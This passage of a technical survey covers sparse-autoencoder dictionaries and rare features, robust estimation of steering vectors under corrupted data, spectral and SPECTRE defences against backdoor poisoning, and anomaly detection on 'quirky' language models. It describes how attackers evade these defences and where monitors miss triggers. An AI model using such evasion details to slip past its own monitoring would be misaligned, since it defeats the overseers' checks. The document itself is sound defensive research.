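| Growth of the loss with $a$ | Common feature ($p=0.01$, $a=1$) | Rare feature ($p=0.000001$, $a=10$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| None above $a=1$ | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,000 |

To match the common feature, the rare one would need a strength of 100 under squared error and 10,000 under a linear loss. If the loss stops growing with the error, no strength is enough. This is a drawback of robustness for interpretability, because the Huber loss limits the influence of a strong, rare and genuine feature as much as that of a corrupted activation.

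### Dictionary size and rare concepts

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) measured how large a dictionary has to be before rare concepts appear in it. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked, but in the largest SAE the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

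They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept they gave the model a short prompt, took the five most active features on the last token, and had the model describe what those features respond to. A human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. Concepts that were common in the training text nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million working features, that is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need around a billion working features.

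Templeton and colleagues speculate that this pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common item has a frequency of about $c/r$ for some constant $c$. The calculation above shows why it might. If all features are equally strong, a dictionary with $N$ working features should cover the $N$ most common ones, and the rarest of these has a frequency of about $c/N$.

Under this rule, finding concepts ten times rarer takes ten times as many features. It also takes ten times as much data, since an SAE presumably needs some minimum number of examples to learn a concept. As Templeton and colleagues note, training compute grows with the product of the two, so it would rise about a hundredfold.

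A sparse autoencoder can represent a concept through a combination of features, even if no single feature corresponds to it. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, but an analyst who searched the dictionary for a New York City feature would not find one.

The study also did not separate the effect of the SAEs' training data from that of the model's. The two sets of text were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in both, and the model itself may have represented it less clearly.

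Later evidence about frequency is less systematic. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public set of SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that reconstruction error is lower for more frequent tokens. They add a lookup table that supplies a base reconstruction for each token, so that the dictionary only has to describe the effect of context. With the table, fewer than 5% of the features responded to any single token, and the SAE reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active features. This should leave more room for rare concepts, but they did not measure whether the SAE learned more of them.

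For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a failure on purple underparts, a rare attribute of birds. None of the four images retrieved through the best-matching feature showed purple underparts. This fits the same relation, but it is only one example.

### Rare features and dead features

A short test can't distinguish a rare feature, which responds when its concept occurs, from a dead feature, which never responds. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2% of the features were dead in the smallest of their three SAEs, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

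A working feature that responds to one token in 12 million, about the rarest that the largest SAE would be expected to find, has a probability of $e^{-10/12}$, or 43%, of staying silent throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature that responds once in a billion tokens would look dead in 99% of such samples. Some of the features counted as dead may therefore have been rare, although it isn't possible to tell from the count how many.

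If a feature is active on a fraction $f$ of tokens, a sample of about $3/f$ tokens gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a frequency of one in a billion, that is 3 billion tokens. An analyst who already suspects what the feature represents can look for it with much less compute by running the network on texts about that concept. Deleting every feature that was silent in a general sample saves memory but may remove the features most needed for monitoring.

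### Training on a chosen domain

Making a rare concept common in the training data is easier than building a billion-feature dictionary. If a concept with strength 10 occurs once in a million tokens of general text but once in a thousand tokens of physics text, training on physics text raises its contribution (strength squared times frequency) from 0.0001 to 0.1.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, turned this idea into a method for training specialised SAEs. They started with a small seed of text from the domain, retrieved similar text from a large corpus, and continued training a general SAE on the result. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by keyword, especially when the SAE was tested on physics text in a different format from the seed. Repeated training on the seed itself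 worsened results on that other format, probably because the SAE learned the layout of the seed documents.

The specialised SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers. To measure this, the researchers multiplied each feature's direction by the network's output matrix to find the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. They counted a word as covered if it was in the top ten for any feature. This measure is indirect, because a feature that promotes a rare word may not respond every time the corresponding concept occurs.

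They also tested whether specialised features help to edit a network. A classifier learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers removed the features most responsible for this and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy on the combination where it did worst was 76.0% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the specialised one. When they retrained the classifier after the removal, the gap shrank to half a percentage point (89.0% and 89.5%). The experiment shows that a specialised SAE describes its domain more completely, but it doesn't show that the SAE finds rare events, partly because gender is a common concept in biographies.

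In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope, a public collection of general SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. They included a feature for infectious mononucleosis, while example features from Gemma Scope on the same text included ones for the words "often" and "get". However, about 94% of the questions and answers came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so some of the improvement may reflect a narrow and repetitive format.

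These experiments partly settle the question that Templeton and colleagues left open. The network stayed the same and only the SAE's training data changed, yet the SAE described the domain better. The network must already have represented some structure that the general SAE missed.

Continued training on one domain has a cost. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, fully retrained a general SAE on United Nations debates. The share of variance that it explained rose from about 0.69 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text. They propose leaving the first SAE unchanged and training a second one, with 1,024 features, on the error that the first makes in the new domain. The sum of the two outputs is the new reconstruction:

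| Text (Qwen2.5-7B) | Variance explained, first SAE | Variance explained, both SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original SAE worked equally well on the debates (0.774) and almost as well on general text, so training on the leftover error may matter less than adding features.

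All these methods require someone to choose the domain. They suit an investigator examining, for example, a model's knowledge of toxic chemicals, but offer little help in finding a failure that nobody has thought to collect examples of. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor seed can cause relevant concepts to be missed.

### The error that SAEs leave behind

If an SAE misses features, traces of them should remain in its reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of this error a linear function of the original activation can predict. For each of three language models, they collected about 247,000 activations, fitted the function on 150,000 and tested it on the rest.

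A linear function predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. It predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, with lower percentages for larger SAEs. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Missing features would appear in the linearly predictable part of an SAE's error, because a feature that the SAE omits leaves its whole component in the error, where a linear function can recover it. In the middle layers, this part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the remaining nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a given level of sparsity. Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part, and the one trained on the nonlinear part fitted worse and produced less interpretable features. They infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, so a larger dictionary may never remove it.

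When O'Neill and colleagues repeated the test on their medical SAEs, the error was less linearly predictable than Gemma Scope's, as one would expect if specialised training had filled in missing features. However, the medical SAEs did worse than Gemma Scope on another measure, leaving more variance unexplained after the linear correction.

Averages over 247,000 activations can't show how much any particular rare feature contributes to an SAE's error, because a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would be expected 0.25 times in such a sample. Together, rare features could still account for much of the error. Under Zipf's law with equal strengths, the features ranked from 10 million to 100 million contribute as much in total as those ranked from 1 million to 10 million. An SAE's error can therefore be large even if each feature it misses contributes a negligible amount. An SAE with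 a small average error can also lack the one feature needed for monitoring.

### Tilting the loss towards the worst-fitted examples

Another approach changes the loss so that badly reconstructed tokens count for more. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average of the losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$ with the tilted loss

$$\tilde L(t)=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\ell_i}\Big)$$

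As $t$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average. Very large positive values give the largest loss, and very large negative values the smallest. Differentiating shows that each example affects training with weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}}$$

If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 25% of the weight under the average, 71% at $t=1$ and 4% at $t=-1$.

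A negative tilt is therefore a robust method. In a test on predicting the activity of chemical compounds, Li, Beirami and colleagues replaced 40% of the training targets with random numbers. The typical error on clean test data was 2.83 with squared error, 1.78 with the Huber loss and 1.10 with a tilt of $t=-2$, close to the 1.07 from training on the clean examples alone. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) recommends a more negative tilt as the training data become more corrupted.

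A positive tilt does the opposite, which can help recover rare features. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, one might contain a missing feature of strength 10 and have a loss of 101, while the others each have a loss of 1. Averaging the losses gives that token 0.02% of the weight, while a tilt of $t=0.1$ gives it 84%.

Muhamed and colleagues used very large positive tilts. In a small SAE trained on children's stories, the tilt lowered the worst errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, it increased the share of rare words that the features covered, and a language model's explanations of the features predicted their activity better. The features were also broader, which the researchers describe as trading precision for recall, since the tilted SAE detects more rare concepts but offers less fine control over each. They warn that the exponentials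 can make training unstable and slow.

The tilt raises the weight of every large loss, whatever its cause. Suppose the same batch also contains a massive activation of 2,500 that the SAE reconstructs to within 1%. The remaining error of 25 gives a squared loss of 625. With $t=0.1$, this token outweighs the one with the rare feature by a factor of about $e^{52}$, so the rare feature has practically no influence. The SAE would have to reconstruct the massive activation to within about 0.4% before the rare feature mattered. A few features can eventually describe massive activations well, because these are predictable. But random noise has no pattern to learn, so its loss stays high and it keeps taking weight from rare features.

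A rare feature differs from noise in that the same direction appears each time the concept occurs, whereas random errors point in different directions. But the tilt works on one batch at a time, and a one-in-a-million concept appears in only about one batch in 244. In the other 243, the extra weight goes to whatever else the SAE fits badly.

Li, Beirami and colleagues offer a partial solution for data with known groups. They apply a negative tilt within each group to suppress noise, and a positive tilt between groups to protect the group with the worst fit. For an SAE, the groups could be known document types, such as languages or subject areas, but an unknown rare concept has no group label.

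### Dropping tokens

Massive activations can dominate the squared error, so researchers often remove them before training an SAE, either by leaving out certain tokens or by filtering activations by vector length. Many also drop tokens for convenience. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 positions of every 1,024-token text, about a fifth of the data, because earlier work had found those tokens easier to reconstruct. This filter is reasonable for measuring average error, but a monitor that used it could detect a trigger phrase in the first few lines of a document only through the phrase's effect on later tokens.

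A token cannot attend to later ones, so its activation depends only on that token and the text before it. If every text opens with the same special marker, the activation at that marker is always the same, and dropping it loses nothing about the input. The marker that closes a user's message in a chat comes after the whole message, so its activation can contain information about the request. A rule that drops all special tokens can also discard this information.

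Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, kept special tokens when they trained SAEs on chat models. They formatted each conversation with the model's own markers and processed it separately, whereas the usual method joins unrelated texts into blocks of fixed length. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 21.1% of the resulting features were high-quality by their measure, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two versions of the usual method. They also report that changing the activations of special tokens through the SAE can improve the model's answers.

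That result shows that special tokens influence the output, but not that they carry information about the input. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, for example, influence the output without carrying such information. Swapping the activation at a special token between two requests would be a more direct test. If the answers stay the same, the token carries little request-specific information, and an analyst can safely drop it. If they change, the analyst could fit a separate model to that position, which would keep its extreme values out of the fit for ordinary tokens while still allowing the position to be monitored.

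## Outliers in the reference data

An anomaly score depends on a set of examples that define normal behaviour, and researchers also use sets of examples to define concepts such as power-seeking. Either kind of set may contain examples that don't belong. The damage they do is easiest to measure with steering vectors, because bad examples in the set change how a language model answers.

### How bad examples change a steering vector

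A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. To build one for power-seeking, the researcher collects pairs of answers to the same prompts, one that shows power-seeking and one that doesn't, and runs them through the model. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations of the two groups at a chosen layer, the steering vector $v$ and its effect on an activation $h$ are

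$$v=\mu_+-\mu_-,\qquad h\;\to\;h+\alpha v$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 typically induces the behaviour, and setting it to −1 suppresses it.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is bad, and that those pairs on their own would give the vector $b$. Since means are averages, the researcher gets

$$\hat v=(1-\varepsilon)\,v+\varepsilon\, b$$

If the bad pairs contain random text, their positive and negative halves have about the same mean, so $b$ is close to zero and $\hat v$ points in the right direction but is too short. If their labels are swapped, $b=-v$ and $\hat v$ shrinks twice as fast. If they demonstrate another behaviour, $b$ points elsewhere and $\hat v$ turns towards it. The table gives this formula's results, assuming for the other behaviour that $b$ is as long as $v$ and that their cosine is −0.67.

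| Bad pairs | Length, random text | Length, swapped labels | Length along $v$, opposing behaviour | Angle from $v$, opposing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 83% | 5° |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 67% | 13° |
| 30% | 70% | 40% | 50% | 24° |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 33% | 42° |

A researcher can compensate for a short vector by raising $\alpha$, but no value of $\alpha$ corrects the direction.

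### Corrupting the examples on purpose

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested all three kinds of corruption on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. They tested six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. The score was the gap between the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't, averaged over the test questions. They set the steering strength using clean data and kept it fixed, so a vector that was too short also lowered the score.

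Steering mostly kept working until 10% to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Random strings of characters had little effect even at 40%, but swapped labels clearly weakened steering beyond 20% for most behaviours. As the formula predicts, both kinds of corruption shortened the measured vector and barely changed its direction.

The ordinary mean is this robust, even though its breakdown point is practically zero, because bad text still produces activations of roughly ordinary size. In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues removed this limit on size by inserting artificial activations directly. These made up 30% of the data and formed a cluster along a random direction, far enough out to turn the steering vector by a chosen angle. Steering got worse as the angle grew, and results varied widely between runs. This suggests that steering works within a cone of directions around the right one.

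Pairs that demonstrated another behaviour did the most harm. When the two behaviours had opposing vectors, such as coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction (cosine −0.67 in the table), these pairs weakened the intended behaviour and usually strengthened the injected one, although the injected behaviour did not increase in some of these tests on the Mistral and OLMo models. When the vectors were similar, the changes were smaller and less consistent. The pairs still pushed the model towards the injected behaviour, but sometimes they also improved steering towards the intended one.

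A developer could easily miss this corruption. If 20% of the pairs demonstrate an unrelated behaviour whose vector has the same length, the resulting vector is the sum of 80% of the intended vector and 20% of the other. A test of the intended behaviour would show only a modest loss. Scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge also hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the problem.

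### The Lee–Valiant estimator

One remedy is to replace the two ordinary means with robust ones. The most successful in these tests came from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. The original version has three steps:

1. Estimate a rough centre $\kappa$ from part of the data. The method splits this part into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages in each coordinate.
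2. Measure how far each remaining point lies from $\kappa$, and set aside the $t$ farthest.
3. Average the deviations of the points that are left and add the result to the centre:

$$\hat\mu=\kappa+\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}(x_i-\kappa)$$

The sum is divided by the full sample size $n$, so each point left out still counts, as if it lay exactly at the centre $\kappa$. Anderson and colleagues describe their version a little differently, as finding the central region from the ordinary mean and giving points outside it less weight the farther out they are.

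Lee and Valiant proved that their estimator is accurate for independent samples from heavy-tailed distributions. They did not prove that it resists deliberate corruption, so its success on steering data is an experimental result.

The estimator matched the vector from clean pairs when random text corrupted up to 30% of the data. When the corruption came from swapped labels, the estimator came close to the clean result except at 40% corruption. In all three models, it also removed most of the effect of injecting an opposing behaviour.

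The robust estimator was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. In the worst example, the intended behaviour was wealth-seeking and the injected one was power-seeking. The estimator treated correct examples as outliers, so the robust vector was more similar to the power-seeking vector than the ordinary difference of means was.

For example, suppose the correct activations have a total variance of 4,000, summed over all dimensions, so their squared distance from their own mean averages 4,000. The injected activations have a total variance of 3,000, and their mean lies at a squared distance of 400 from the correct mean. Their squared distance from the correct mean therefore averages only 3,400. If 160 of 800 examples are injected and the method discards the 160 farthest, it may discard only correct ones, which would raise the injected share from 20% to 25%.

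### Why most robust means did not help

Anderson and colleagues also tried a median of means, trimming in each coordinate, and quantum entropy scoring, which removes points that contribute to directions with unusually large variance. Most of these gave almost the same vector as the ordinary mean, and quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Taking a robust mean of the differences within each pair generally worked less well than taking the difference between two robust means.

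The result for quantum entropy scoring is odd because the method did best in an earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025). That study examined activations with about as many dimensions as examples, or more. This is true of steering, which uses 800 pairs and often 4,096 dimensions.

Many robust mean estimators filter the data by variance. They rely on the clean data having variance 1 in every direction, so that a group of bad points that shifts the mean noticeably must also raise the variance in some direction. The filter finds the direction of largest variance, removes extreme points along it, and repeats until the largest variance falls below a threshold, usually about 1.7 for 10% contamination.

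That threshold fails when data are scarce. With 500 clean examples in 500 dimensions, the largest variance in the sample is typically close to

$$\big(1+\sqrt{d/n}\,\big)^2=4$$

purely by chance. The filter therefore never stops, and deletes good points until few are left. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to allow for this and compared the errors at 10% contamination:

| Method, 500 dimensions | Error, 500 examples | Error, 200 examples |
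|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Variance filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Variance filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

Averaging only the good examples would give an expected error of about 1.05 with 500 examples and 1.67 with 200, so the corrected filters did about as well as possible. The researchers made the task easier by giving the filters the true share of bad examples. In further tests, the performance of the best methods depended little on the share they were given, as long as it was not too low.

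Means were harder to estimate from real activations. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and added others in which it means a subject of study. They took the activations for "field" from four small language models and tried to recover the mean of the farmland activations. The corrected variance filter failed badly. Quantum entropy scoring almost matched the mean of the correct examples, but only when the researchers stopped it after it had removed twice the expected number of bad points. A simplified Lee–Valiant estimator also did well on three of the four models.

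Anderson and colleagues suspect that quantum entropy scoring failed on steering data because the correct activations are too far from Gaussian, and that having more dimensions than examples makes this worse. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because when they repeated some of the tests with 8,068 pairs, the Lee–Valiant estimator still removed only part of the damage.

Theory gives a further reason not to rely on more data. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* that if the bad examples can be anything, some error remains even with unlimited data, and this error grows in proportion to the share of bad examples. For example, if two Gaussians have standard deviation 1 and means 0.28 apart, an adversary who controls 10% of the data can add different bad examples to each so that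 the two mixtures become identical. No method can then tell which mean is correct.

The limit disappears if the bad examples have a known structure. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that each one comes from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the good examples but a different mean. Their algorithm can then recover the correct mean to any desired accuracy, as long as most examples are good. It may need a huge amount of data, because part of the required sample size grows exponentially with one over the squared error, so halving the error raises that part to the fourth power.

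### Finding poisoned examples by their variance

Several years before the steering experiments, researchers had tried to find bad examples from their joint effect on the variance. They were looking for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. For example, the attacker adds a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, to some pictures of aeroplanes and labels them "bird". A network trained on these pictures classifies ordinary images correctly but classifies marked aeroplanes as birds.

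Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted such backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. As few as 250 poisoned images could make a network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. To find the poisoned images, they trained a network on the suspect data, collected its activations for all images with a given label, and computed PC1. Each image's score was its squared deviation from the mean along PC1. They removed the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as they expected to be poisoned, and trained a new network on the rest.

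The covariance of a mixture shows why this can work. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the images be poisoned, let $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ be the covariances of the clean and poisoned activations, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their means. The covariance of all the activations together is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_0+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

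The last term adds variance only along the line between the two means. If it is large enough, PC1 turns towards that line, and the poisoned images get high scores. Tran and colleagues call this extra variance a spectral signature. They prove that PC1 separates the two groups if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in any direction within either group. At 5% poisoning, the means have to be about 11 standard deviations apart.

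The method often found every poisoned image, and the backdoor's success rate fell to within one percentage point of its rate in a network trained on clean data. The method did not work on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between images hid the mark. Training the network makes the mark easier to find because it strengthens any signal that predicts the label.

### SPECTRE and the quantum entropy score

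PC1 won't separate poisoned images from clean ones if the activations vary more along some other direction than along the one that distinguishes the two groups. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along a second, and 2.5% of the images are poisoned, which shifts their activations by 10 along the second. The poisoning raises the variance along the second direction to only about 3.4, so PC1 still follows the first.

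Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this is common. Tran and colleagues' method failed when 64 to 256 images were poisoned with a one-pixel mark. It removed clean images instead, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than it would have been without the defence. An attacker can also spread the signature over several directions by using a different pixel in each group of training images and all the pixels together at test time. At 10% poisoning, the method removed 94% of the poisoned images when they shared one pixel, but missed most of them when the attacker used two.

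SPECTRE first reduces the activations from 4,096 dimensions to a much smaller number, $k$, because its covariance estimator needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples in $d$ dimensions. In the original space that would be billions of images, and each class has 5,000. SPECTRE then robustly estimates the clean mean and covariance and whitens the data, rescaling them so that the clean activations have variance 1 in every direction. In the example above, the variance in the first direction falls from 100 to 1, while the variance in the second stays at about 3.4, so the second direction becomes PC1.

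The covariance estimate has to be robust because an ordinary one includes the poisoned images. Whitening with an ordinary estimate gives the whole dataset a variance of 1 in every direction, which removes the signature. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which filtering after ordinary whitening, or without any whitening, does not lower the share of poisoned data.

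SPECTRE then ranks the images by a quantum entropy score, a method introduced by Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They wanted to find points that look ordinary one at a time but together distort the mean or covariance, possibly in several directions. For a whitened activation $x$ with coordinate $c_j$ along the $j$-th principal component, SPECTRE's version of the score is

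$$\tau=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j^2}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\exp\!\Big(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j-1}{\lambda_1-1}\Big)$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along that component and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with steering strength.) At $\alpha=0$, all directions have the same weight, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the weight moves to the directions with the most excess variance, until only PC1 counts.

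Suppose the whitened data have 50 dimensions, with a variance of 3 in one, 2.5 in another and 1 in the other 48. The weight is then distributed as follows:

| $\alpha$ | Direction with variance 3 | Direction with variance 2.5 | Other 48 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| 4 | 45% | 16% | 39% |
| 8 | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| ∞ | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At $\alpha=0$, ordinary variation in 48 uninformative directions can drown the signal. With only PC1, a group of poisoned images in the second direction goes unnoticed. Hayase and colleagues counted the poisoned images that remained after removing the highest-scoring ones:

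| Attack | Poisoned images | Left at $\alpha=0$ | Left at $\alpha=4$ | Left using PC1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The SPECTRE paper used $\alpha=4$ throughout, and the method removed the one-pixel backdoor completely at every number of poisoned images tested. But the number of dimensions has to suit the data, and the paper reports that even a moderate choice of 60 can make the method fail completely. It gives a separate procedure for choosing the number.

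Later tests have been less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tried SPECTRE on an attack that hides its trigger in a small synthetic training set. SPECTRE worked on some datasets, including one of house numbers, but could not separate poisoned from clean images on CIFAR-10. This result and the failure of quantum entropy scoring on steering data suggest that the method depends heavily on how the clean activations are distributed.

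### A rare but correct subgroup

All these methods assume that the bad examples are a minority and that they differ geometrically from the good ones. If more than half the pairs for a steering vector have swapped labels, $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative and the vector points backwards. A robust mean that follows the majority will then give a vector for the wrong behaviour.

The second assumption fails in both directions. Bad examples may look like good ones, as power-seeking examples did among the wealth-seeking examples, and good examples may look unusual. The term $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$ doesn't depend on whether the smaller group is poisoned, so a correct subgroup has the same spectral signature as a poisoned one of the same size and at the same distance.

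Suppose 5,000 images are labelled "bird". They include 250 correctly labelled ostriches, whose mean activation lies 15 standard deviations from that of the other birds, and 125 poisoned aeroplanes, whose mean lies 10 standard deviations away in a direction at right angles to the first. Within each of the three groups, activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. The ostriches add about 10.7 to the variance along their direction and the aeroplanes add about 2.4 along theirs, so PC1 points towards the ostriches. A defender who expects 125 poisoned images removes the 188 images with the highest scores, all of which are ostriches. The backdoor survives, and the new network has only 62 ostriches left to learn from.

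Robust whitening might solve this problem or make no difference. If the covariance estimate includes the ostriches as ordinary data, whitening scales down variation along their direction and the aeroplanes stand out. If the estimate excludes the ostriches, they still stand out more than the aeroplanes, and a quantum entropy score with $\alpha=4$ would remove them first. The defender cannot tell from the scores alone whether the estimate included the ostriches.

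Anderson and Phillips saw signs of this problem in a simulation with three equally common groups of good data and one group of bad data. The variance filter got worse as contamination rose, which had not happened when the good data formed a single Gaussian. They suggest that the filter may have discarded one of the good groups entirely. Each good group made up about a third of the good data, so a group does not have to be rare for this problem to arise.

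Inspecting the flagged examples before deleting them would resolve the ostrich case, since anyone can see that the 188 images show birds. It would also expose most swapped labels in a steering dataset. Inspection is less effective against an attacker who prepares for it. Hayase and colleagues describe attacks in which the poisoned images blend two classes and still look correctly labelled, so a person inspecting them would probably keep them.

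## Detecting model failures from activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a network produced by unusual internal processing, whether or not the outputs themselves look wrong. Paul Christiano proposed the approach, which compares each new input with a trusted set, in 2022. It is attractive because it does not require specifying the failure in advance or fully understanding how the network works. Backdoors are the usual test case because researchers who plant one know which inputs trigger it. Unlike a search for poisoned training examples, the detector runs while the network is in use, and it often has to classify a single input in isolation.

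### Quirky language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on models that answer correctly for some people and wrongly for others. In the original datasets, by Mallen and colleagues (2024), questions labelled "Alice" have correct answers, while those labelled "Bob" have answers produced by a faulty rule of thumb. The questions cover arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and several other topics. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to behave this way. They fitted detectors to activations from easy questions that the model answered as Alice, then tested them on hard questions, where a good detector should give higher anomaly scores to Bob questions than to Alice questions.

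With only two names, a detector can succeed by detecting that a prompt does not contain "Alice". The researchers therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names and the test set contained twelve other names of each kind, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, this change raised the AUROC only on modular addition, and in many cases lowered it a lot. Much of the apparent success on the original datasets probably came from the names.

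The researchers distinguished two settings. An online detector has only the trusted set and must judge each input as it arrives. An offline detector also has the whole unlabelled test set, so it can use what the anomalies have in common. The table gives AUROC averaged over datasets:

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy score | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
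| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Number of new SAE features | Online | not reported | 0.737 |
| SAE features, distance ignoring correlations | Online | not reported | 0.729 |

The quantum entropy score, which gives most weight to directions with excess variance, did best on both models. Here the trusted set provided the covariance for whitening, so no robust estimate was needed. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

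The offline figures are hard to apply to rare failures because anomalies were common in the test data. As with poisoned images, the extra variance is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of anomalies. It is 25,000 times smaller when one input in 100,000 is anomalous than when half of them are, so the direction would no longer stand out.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not improve detection on average. One SAE score counts the features that activate on a test input but did not activate on any trusted example. On addition problems it separated the two groups almost perfectly (0.998, against 0.925 for the Mahalanobis distance), but its results across datasets and layers correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, so the two methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets and layers. The researchers trained the SAEs on the base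 model, before fine-tuning, so the SAEs may have lacked features for whatever the fine-tuning added. The score also counts a rare but harmless feature as new if no trusted example activates it.

Results depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over all detectors, the AUROC was:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
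| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on both the population and the sentiment questions, but the average detector did no better than guessing. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet detectors averaged 0.878 on that task. They must have responded to something other than a change in the answers, possibly to what the model had learned about the names from other examples.

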